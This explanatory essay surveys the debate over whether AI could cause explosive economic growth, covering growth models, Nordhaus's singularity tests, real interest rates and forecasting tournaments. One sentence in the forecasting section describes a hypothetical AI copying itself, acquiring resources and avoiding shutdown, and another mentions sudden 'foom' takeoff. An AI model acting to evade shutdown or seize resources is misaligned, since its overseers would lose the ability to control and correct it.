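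So the dispute depends on the elasticity, on how many tasks stay human, and on how long automation takes. Erdil and Besiroglu took their elasticity from a review of American studies that found values between 0.45 and 0.87. Those studies measure how easily firms replace labour with capital, which is different from the elasticity used in the table. When wages rise, firms automate some tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace than it is within any fixed set of tasks. The correct figure for the table is therefore probably lower, which supports Clancy's argument. Epoch AI later built a simulation of AI and the economy called GATE, and reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that bottlenecks slowed growth less than its researchers had expected. But a simulation only works out the consequences of an assumed elasticity, so it can't be used to measure the real one.

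The formula also assumes unlimited output from the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that this assumption could be far from accurate, since all the world's hardware in 2023 could have run at most perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers. If AI only multiplied the work done on each task by ten, even full automation could not raise output more than tenfold without new ideas.

Clancy thought history was evidence against a sudden jump. Cranes replaced dockworkers, robots replaced assembly workers and computers replaced people who calculated by hand. Firms could in principle have multiplied those machines without limit, the displaced workers moved to other jobs, and high wages always encouraged inventors to automate the remaining human tasks, yet growth stayed at 2%. Besiroglu answered that each earlier machine automated one small part of production and forced firms to reorganise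 around it, whereas a sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. Developers could also make AI more capable by adding computing power, relying less on human ingenuity than earlier automation had. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 90% within a few decades.

Besiroglu's answer explains how AI could be different, but in 2023 the growth figures showed no sign of it. Clancy pointed out that the computing power used for AI had, by Besiroglu's own figure, grown 100-million-fold in a decade without speeding up the economy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a bottleneck holds back growth until AI can do most tasks, early increases in computing power should have little effect on output.

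Aghion and colleagues found another limit, which applies even if machines do all of the research. In one of their examples, where AI invents everything but people still make the goods, income explodes only if existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier on balance. Most evidence suggests that discoveries are getting harder. They compared research to fishing, which AI might do better, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth explodes even though ideas get harder to find, because AI also makes the goods, so output grows with the number of machines and funds ever more research.

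### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 2017 model, later tried to quantify it with Christopher Tonetti, his colleague at Stanford. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft dated March 2026, they first measured how much past growth came from automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one since the early twentieth century. They called this measurement "heroic". They estimated that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

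They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared, because the tasks still done by people would have limited growth even as machines improved. The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

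Jones and Tonetti assumed an elasticity of 0.3, below the range that Erdil and Besiroglu used. They put the work of office and other cognitive workers at a third of American output, and calculated that output would rise by only 18% if AI did all of this work in unlimited amounts and at no cost. But this calculation leaves the displaced workers, who make up half of the labour force, idle. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%. Even that gain would happen only once, and would equal about twenty years of growth at 2%.

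Their simulations of the future let automation speed up research, which then speeds up automation. In one scenario, machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

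In the slow scenario, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether AI can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks can never be automated, so growth figures from the next few decades could not show which is true. The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the starting rate in the slow one, so it describes an economy already growing faster than it has historically.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. He readily accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out.

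The objections to the model concern what it omits. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, noted that all ideas in it belong to a single stock, which makes every task more productive at once. Real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the profits are greatest. The single stock also rules out AI that improves AI in particular, and the model has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey conceded that suggesting such additions is much easier than building them into a model. Besiroglu made the same point about inventors in 2023, and Clancy's answer still applies. Inventors have always had this incentive, so it already helped produce the historical pace of automation on which Jones and Tonetti based their slow scenario. The lack of digital workers is a more serious omission, because Besiroglu's case depends on them.

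Jones and Tonetti's forecasts have also changed considerably as they revised the paper. The March draft forecasts growth of just under 10% by 2040 in the fast scenario, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, reports a forecast of 13%. The blogger expected at least 30% by then because he thought AI would automate tasks sooner than Jones was willing to imagine.

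### Land, law and laboratory time

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Some jobs need robots or scarce materials. In others, an AI might have to learn at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has written down how to do the work. Crops take time to grow, and diseases to progress. People may want human teachers, performers and judges. And much intelligence goes into contests that add nothing to total output, such as advertising and lawsuits, which better AI on both sides would only intensify.

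Besiroglu thought a scarce resource could prevent explosive growth only if it was vital, had no substitute even with much better technology, and was so limited that great effort could not increase the supply tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu checked whether energy or land met these conditions. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, so output could grow almost a hundredfold before land ran short, even if nobody learned to use land more efficiently.

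At 30% growth, an economy would use up that room in less than 18 years. Physical limits would therefore end an explosion fairly soon, but they would not prevent one. The speed of construction is a harder problem, because using sunlight requires building solar panels and power lines. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that China had sustained growth of about 10% a year, with single years near 15%, so explosive growth would require only twice its best pace. But China was catching up, and could copy or buy machines that richer countries had already developed.

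They also made a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, the limit on population growth. By a standard statistical rule, this suggests a 40% chance of meeting another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. A single case is very little evidence, and they settled on a lower figure because they found no resource that looked likely to run out before then.

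On regulation, Besiroglu argued that bans would be hard to enforce because the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, hobbyists could afford in ten years what only the largest companies could afford in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu also pointed out that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers took the technology abroad anyway.

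Both arguments are about stopping a technology from spreading, but most of the rules on Clancy's list restrict its use. A hobbyist who trains a medical AI at home still can't sell a drug without clinical trials, and smuggled looms weren't subject to malpractice law. Besiroglu's better argument was that governments would have an incentive to allow AI. If AI could multiply a country's output many times over, a government that kept it out of hospitals and building sites would give up a great deal, and rival countries might let it in. Clancy agreed that governments would eventually change the rules, but thought democracies would take a long time to do it.

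Slow experiments limit research more directly. If half of a research project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. Besiroglu thought that researchers with a thousand times as much thinking available would also find ways to wait less. They could launch a hundred different rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. They could also plan experiments better and replace some with simulations. This is plausible for rockets and chips, whose physics engineers understand well, but less so for a drug meant to delay dementia, because a thousand simultaneous trials would still have to wait for the patients to age. Clancy called these answers "pretty speculative", and neither man had measurements of how much waiting researchers could avoid.

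### The odds

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth. They used Davidson's threshold of 30% a year, not the dialogue's 20%. They rated five objections "unlikely" to succeed (a 10% to 33% chance): regulation, scarce resources, slow automation, AI that is too unreliable to use, and official statistics that miss the growth. They rated the other four "very unlikely" (1% to 10%): that research might prove harder than expected, that people might insist on human-made goods, that earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and that physical laws set a limit.

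They concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", meaning 33% to 66%, if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives this century. They called any figure below 20% unreasonably low, which excludes most of Clancy's range.

If the nine obstacles were independent, the separate ratings would put the chance of avoiding all of them between 9% and 57%, or at about 24% using the middle of each range. Erdil and Besiroglu arrived at a higher figure because they thought the obstacles were correlated. If large numbers of AIs are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around shortages, slow experiments and unreliable software. But if AI turns out to be less powerful than Erdil and Besiroglu expect, many of the obstacles will remain at once. Clancy made the same observation about Besiroglu's answers on regulation, which assume that AI is valuable enough to overcome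 political resistance.

Clancy's number was also low because he expected bottlenecks to add up, though he did not think any single one would prevent explosive growth. Suppose AI could produce growth of 40% a year, and three obstacles each reduce growth by a fifth. One alone leaves growth at 32%, above the threshold, but all three bring it down to about 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly judged obstacles one at a time, which misses this combined effect.

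Besiroglu moved towards Clancy by the end of the dialogue, replacing his 65% with a range of 25% to 75%. Clancy did not change his estimate. He distrusted models applied so far outside the conditions they were built for, since a simplification that is harmless at 2% growth might be badly wrong at 20%. That is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but it applies equally to models in which growth stays slow, so Clancy had to rely on the long record of steady growth to reach a figure as low as 10%. In *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he wrote that the two sides were still exchanging the same arguments and traced the deadlock to such starting beliefs.

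### The Stanford seminar, October 2025

On 27 October 2025 Besiroglu discussed the disagreement between economists and AI researchers in a seminar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab with its director, Erik Brynjolfsson. By then he ran Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and his co-founder, Ege Erdil, expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible, but were convinced that explosive growth would come.

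The abstract of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (2025) contrasts economists who expect growth of 2% more or less indefinitely with AI researchers who expect Dyson spheres (structures built around a star to collect its energy) soon. Alma Mater, a student-run platform, gives the figures in its identically titled report on the seminar. Leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Robert Gordon and Charles Jones, said in a survey that they expected world growth of about 2% a year over the coming century, and most were 90% confident that it would be between 1% and 4%. Paul Christiano, by contrast, gave a 40% chance of a Dyson sphere by 2040.

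Jones is among the cautious economists, although he helped write the models in which income becomes infinite. At Epoch AI, Besiroglu's former employer, some researchers doubt the most extreme forecasts of rapid growth. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) urged people who expect Dyson spheres soon after AI automates AI research to think harder about what building one would take. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%, with the economist Daron Acemoglu's near the bottom.

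Alma Mater lists three reasons for the economists' doubts, all of them habits of the profession. Economists extrapolate from the steady growth since the Second World War, prefer simple models based on data they already have, and usually study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper rather than when a new kind of ability appears. The list omits bottlenecks, although Clancy had made that argument in 2023 and Jones's forecasts depend on it. An economist could drop all three habits and still expect slow growth, because people may still have to do some essential tasks even when the technology is entirely new. The report attributes no arguments to Brynjolfsson, so it does not show whether he raised bottlenecks.

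Besiroglu also presented a calculation at the seminar. A modern data-centre processor costs about $50,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, a processor doing a person's job could earn enough within a year to pay for another, so the stock of AI workers could double every year.

Erdil and Besiroglu's own model gives a much lower figure. If each AI worker costs $50,000, a fifth of output is invested, and there are no new ideas, the economy grows by about 13% a year. To reach 30%, it would have to invest 46% of its output. The seminar calculation gives faster growth because it assumes that everything the processors earn is reinvested and that the millionth AI worker earns as much as the first. In the model, people consume most of the output, and the AI workers also need buildings and equipment. Growth of 13% would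 still be far beyond anything a leading economy has sustained, and cheaper processors would raise it.

Besiroglu finished by asking what evidence would change economists' minds. One example was a long period of growth below 2% despite major advances in AI, but this would support the economists. Another was AI that did complex office work cheaply in realistic workplace simulations. That would be strong evidence that AI can automate a large share of tasks, but Jones and Tonetti already allow for this by supposing that AI does all cognitive work at no cost. Their forecast would change only if AI were taking over the physical and personal work that they expect to remain, such as rewiring a house or calming a confused patient.

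## Economists' tests for an approaching singularity

By the time Besiroglu asked at Stanford what evidence would change economists' minds, William Nordhaus of Yale had already listed some. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out how national statistics should move if growth were about to accelerate sharply, then checked whether American statistics were moving that way. Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity and concluded that it was not near. A journal published the final version, Nordhaus (2021), six years later. In 2023 three other economists proposed a different test, which uses interest rates to infer what investors expect.

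### How cheap computing could make growth accelerate

Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. Economic growth did not accelerate sharply, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Information can't replace food, and most goods still require labour, energy and materials. Whether cheap computing can speed up the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well information can replace everything else.

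Suppose an economy makes only information and handicrafts, and information gets 10% cheaper every year while handicrafts do not. If the elasticity is below one, people buy more information but spend a shrinking share of their income on it. Handicrafts come to dominate spending, and growth slows towards the rate at which handicrafts improve. The economist William Baumol called this the "cost disease". If the elasticity is above one, the share spent on information rises, and growth climbs towards 10%. The climb can be very slow. With an elasticity of 1.25, computers' share of spending would have risen from 2.0% to 2.6% in the decade after 2000, almost exactly as it did. This would have added only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

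Production offers a faster route, because machines can help to make more machines. Let *K* be the stock of information capital, *A* its productivity, which improves at a constant rate *h*, and *Y* output. If the elasticity between this capital and labour is above one, capital earns a growing share of income until output is nearly proportional to *A* × *K*. If people save a share *s* of output, and wear and tear is small enough to ignore, the growth rate is then

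*g* = *h* + *s* × *Y*/*K*

Output per unit of capital, *Y*/*K*, rises at the rate *h*, so growth keeps accelerating. If *h* is 10%, people save 20% of output, and the capital stock equals three years' output, the economy grows by about 17% a year. After seven years, *Y*/*K* has doubled and growth is 23%, and after another seven, growth is 37%.

In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant labour force, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soar, although workers' share of income falls towards zero. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant. Nordhaus was therefore testing for a gradual economic explosion, which requires neither recursive self-improvement nor a machine smarter than people.

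### Nordhaus's seven tests

The table lists the signs Nordhaus looked for and what he found in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Sign | Expected if growth is about to take off | Finding | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly the other way after 1929 | No |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949, with a slight decline | No |
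| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by about half a point a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% a year | No |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises rapidly | Fell slowly after 1960 | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
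| Real wages | Grow faster and faster | Grew 2.6% a year in the 1990s, then 1.5% a year | No |

For the two signs that did fit, Nordhaus estimated how long the trends would take to reach the levels expected near a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

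These dates are less secure than they look, because Nordhaus extended the trends as straight lines, which his own model does not predict. With a capital share of 40%, an elasticity of 1.25, and quality-adjusted capital per worker growing by 12% a year, the model implies that the share rises by about 0.6 points a year, close to the pace he measured, with the rise speeding up later. The slow rise he measured is therefore consistent with the early decades of a singularity in his model.

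The price test is stronger evidence for his conclusion. The simulation assumes that capital improves by 10% a year, whereas American capital goods as a whole became cheaper relative to wages by at most 1.5% a year. Computers improved much faster, but most capital is buildings and ordinary equipment.

### The same signs at the end of 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Since the end of 2019 output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% over the previous twelve years and close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

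Nordhaus's test concerns total factor productivity, which shows almost no recovery. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged AI's effect on productivity to be small so far, and thought the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI.

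Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is more hopeful. As Feng (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected productivity growth to settle near 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He thought perhaps a tenth of firms had learned to use AI well. Productivity had fallen at some others, he believed, because they were paying staff to experiment with AI without results yet, but it would recover later.

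Erik Brynjolfsson has a public bet on productivity growth with Robert Gordon, an economist who thinks that electricity, plumbing and antibiotics mattered far more than information technology. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year for nearly seven years, so he needs only about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. But the bet is about whether the slump of the 2010s would last. Because 1.8% is below the average since 1947, he could win easily without any sign of explosive growth.

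The income figures fit Nordhaus's hypothesis better. Employees' compensation made up 49.6% of all income earned in the US economy between July and September, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers nonfarm businesses and includes the self-employed, workers' share was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves about 47% for capital. At the rate Nordhaus measured, capital's share would still take about seventy years to reach 80%.

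The decline also began too early for AI to have started it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated it to 2001 in a November speech, noting that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% for the previous half-century (summarised in EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, stressed that workers' bargaining position had worsened over the past five years. Nordhaus himself warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the earlier change.

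Wage growth can help distinguish these explanations. In Nordhaus's model, wages grow extremely fast, but workers' share of income shrinks because output grows even faster. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by only 0.7%. Workers' share fell because pay lagged behind fairly ordinary output growth, which looks more like a change in how income is divided than the start of explosive growth. AI could still have contributed by weakening some workers' bargaining position.

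Investment fits Nordhaus's hypothesis best. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Total business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, while private investment excluding data centres and their equipment has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP. Computers must therefore make up a growing share of the capital stock, as the hypothesis requires.

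The data-centre boom has added surprisingly little to GDP. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. He estimated that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or by 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom.

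Furman's figure measures the effect of spending on data centres and leaves out what the AI inside them produces, so it would be much the same if the machines turned out to be useless. According to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI boom will be larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms were. None of those led to explosive growth, so the size of a construction boom is a poor predictor of the growth that follows.

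Under Nordhaus's hypothesis, capital goods should be getting cheaper at an accelerating rate, but Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and other data-centre supplies have become more expensive. A shortage can explain this, since demand for chips has grown faster than factories can expand. A given AI task may also keep getting cheaper while chip prices rise, because better algorithms need fewer chips. But a chip shortage is itself the kind of bottleneck that Clancy expected.

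### What interest rates say about investors' expectations

All these statistics describe the past. In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, the return that lenders earn after inflation. If investors expected advanced AI soon, they argued, long-term real rates would be high, whether people thought AI would make them rich or kill them. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today, so fewer would be willing to lend and borrowers would have to pay more. That November the three turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

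The standard formula behind this argument is

real rate = impatience + factor × growth

Impatience is the extra return that people want simply for waiting. The factor measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If the factor is 1, a person whose income doubles gets half as much benefit from one more dollar. With impatience of 1% and a factor of 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience. If everyone believed that humanity had a 5% chance of dying out each year, the 3% rate would rise to about 8%.

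Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either AI of this kind was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating the chance that it would. Anyone who believed the second could try to profit by taking out long loans at those low rates.

The effect is much weaker if investors are unsure. If they were certain that growth would stay at 2% for twenty years and then jump to 30%, the formula would give a 30-year real rate of a little over 12%. If they gave the jump a 10% chance and otherwise expected growth to stay at 2%, the rate would rise from 3% to just 3.3%. A 50% chance would raise it only to about 5%. A bond pays the same amount either way, but the money would be worth very little to an owner made rich by the jump, so the bond's price depends mostly on its value if growth stays at 2%. Low rates are therefore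 good evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth, but they are compatible with investors giving it a one-in-ten chance.

Nordhaus had predicted the opposite in passing, writing that real interest rates would fall to zero as superintelligent capital took over. His equations do not support this. When output is proportional to *A* × *K*, each unit of capital earns more every year, so borrowers could pay higher interest rates.

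### Why real rates have risen

Real rates have risen since 2023. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) reports that the real rate on ten-year US government debt was 2.90% on 4 December 2026. The nominal ten-year rate had risen by 0.90 percentage points in a year, all of it from the real rate, because investors expected less inflation than they had a year earlier. The 30-year real rate was between 2.4% and 2.8% in early 2026, according to *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (Convextrade).

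If impatience is 1% and the factor multiplying growth is 1, a real rate of 2.9% corresponds to expected growth of 1.9%, which is ordinary. The rise in the rate over the year is harder to dismiss, because if AI accounted for all of it, it would match an increase of about nine percentage points in the chance that money becomes worthless within ten years, through either extinction or extreme abundance.

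Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested in August that these rates might partly reflect hopes of an AI productivity boom, as Yasmin (2026) reported in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*. But a bank that forecasts a productivity boom may mean only an extra percentage point of growth, which would be enough to explain the whole rise in rates without explosive growth.

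AI could also raise interest rates because data centres cost so much, even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the highest real rates in more than a decade to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. In Furman's simulation, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to stop the additional spending from causing inflation.

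The economist Robin Brooks blamed high long-term rates on government deficits instead, and tested his view against a fall in the stock market in early November 2026, when investors sold AI shares because they feared tighter rules on data centres. He reasoned that rates should have dropped if AI had been holding them up, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found essentially no change. Three weeks earlier, however, the ten-year rate had fallen by 0.09 points in a day despite two bad inflation reports. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to worries about AI. Nervous investors often move money from shares into government bonds, which lowers rates for a while and need not reflect any new belief about growth in the 2040s, so these two episodes cannot settle why long-term rates were high.

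The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three statistical models of the rise in Treasury yields. All three attributed much of the rise to expectations that short-term rates would stay higher, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Such expectations are compatible with faster growth, but also with a central bank fighting inflation.

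The formula may also mislead. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only brings more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. But AI might also bring goods that nobody can buy today. Someone who expects a very expensive treatment for ageing to appear in 2045 has a strong reason to save for it, and if enough people did so, real rates could stay low before a boom.

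### What the tests could miss

Nordhaus considered the objection that GDP leaves out free services such as online maps. Businesses buy most information technology, and GDP already counts the gains that appear in their output, as when the technology helps an airline fill its planes. For households, he assumed that people spent half an hour a day on the internet for pleasure and valued that time at $9 an hour more than the television or housework it replaced. The missing value came to about 0.7% of GDP in 2015, or 0.04 percentage points of growth a year since 1995. Free AI services may be worth much more than that, but their uncounted value would have to increase by more than a quarter of GDP every year to hide growth of 30% a year. The two signs that fit his hypothesis also depend little on how prices are measured, because they are shares of income and capital in current dollars.

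Delays are a more serious problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated annualised third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9%. If Furman is right that many firms are still learning to use AI, today's statistics are also a poor guide to what existing systems will eventually do. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Markets react faster, but they can be wrong for a long time. A trader who expects explosive growth can bet that bond prices will fall, and will make money once enough other investors agree. If they agree only when the boom is obvious, the trader may carry losses for years. A trader who expects extinction has even less to gain, because no one would survive to collect the profits. Investors are not ignoring AI. Furman notes that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American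 public companies since ChatGPT appeared. But investors can expect a few firms to earn huge profits without expecting explosive growth across the whole economy.

Nordhaus was confident that an era without human workers would "flash sufficient warning signals" and give people time to prepare. His model supports this, since it has capital displacing labour over several decades. But if Yudkowsky is right about foom, AI could take off without first raising wages, chip prices or capital's share of income. The takeoff could also begin and end before the statistics for that quarter appeared. The bureau's revised figures for July to September, for example, were published on 8 December. Bond traders could react within minutes, but only if the company developing the AI told them what was happening.

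## Forecasting exercises that brought the two sides together

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has asked people directly what they expect and why. Interest rates don't show this for individuals because they combine the expectations of millions of investors. The institute ran a tournament in 2022, then a smaller study in which opponents worked through each other's arguments, and then a large survey of economists, AI experts and others in 2025 and 2026.

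### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 were experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute also gave prizes for predicting what the other group would say, which is hard to do without understanding that group's best arguments.

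One question was whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in any year before 2100, so merely recovering from a slump would not be enough. The threshold was half of Davidson's 30%, and a single year above it would count, whatever caused the growth.

The median superforecaster initially put the chance at 5%, and the median AI expert at 25%. Matt Clancy recalled in *Asterisk* in August 2026 that after months of argument, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' was still 25%. The AI experts' median had gone from five times the superforecasters' to ten times. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* said the whole plan had been for the two groups to converge.

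Clancy used these figures to illustrate the quarrel between economists and technologists, but the tournament did not compare economists with AI researchers. Superforecasters earn the title mainly by predicting geopolitical events over short periods, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* cautions that nobody had tested them on questions about the distant future. Clancy also described all 80 experts as AI experts, but the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says they came from various fields relevant to existential risk, including nuclear war and biological threats. The AI specialists were a small group, so their median of 25% could easily have been different with a few other participants.

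The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than either group expected on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% respectively, and the superforecasters only 9%, 7% and 20%.

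Each result was therefore two to three and a half times as likely under the experts' forecasts. That is a reason to trust the experts more about the next generation of models, but a weaker reason to trust them more about economic growth. Someone can badly underestimate test scores and still be right that the economy hardly responds, and a forecaster who made that combination of predictions would have done fairly well in the years since 2022.

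### The adversarial collaboration

The participants had dozens of questions to answer, so they may never have properly considered each other's arguments. To find out, the institute recruited 22 people with opposed views on AI for what it called an adversarial collaboration. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on it over two months. They had to summarise the other side's main arguments well enough to satisfy the people who held them. *Asterisk* reports that their forecasts still did not converge.

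The study's main forecast was about disaster, not growth. The institute reports that the participants who worried about AI ended with a median estimate of a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics' median was 0.12%. Both groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most informative was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

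The two groups were much closer when they looked further ahead. The worried participants gave a median probability of 40% that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive. Hours of argument about AI can do little to settle that if people's sense of how fast the world changes is based on something other than AI.

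### The survey of 2025–26

The third study did include economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations.

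Three scenarios described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a good assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, completes half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate one, it completes almost all programming jobs that take five days, runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drives taxis anywhere a person could. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

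The scenarios described what AI systems could do, not how widely they were used. A system counted as able to do a task only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person, but respondents could assume that laws or habits would delay its adoption. This separation lets researchers ask economists what would happen if AI researchers were right about AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 13% and the public at 18%. Respondents then forecast American growth, both according to their actual beliefs and assuming each scenario in turn. The table shows average probabilities for the scenarios and median forecasts for growth.

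| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth expected for 2045–2049 | Annual growth if AI progress is rapid | 80% range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

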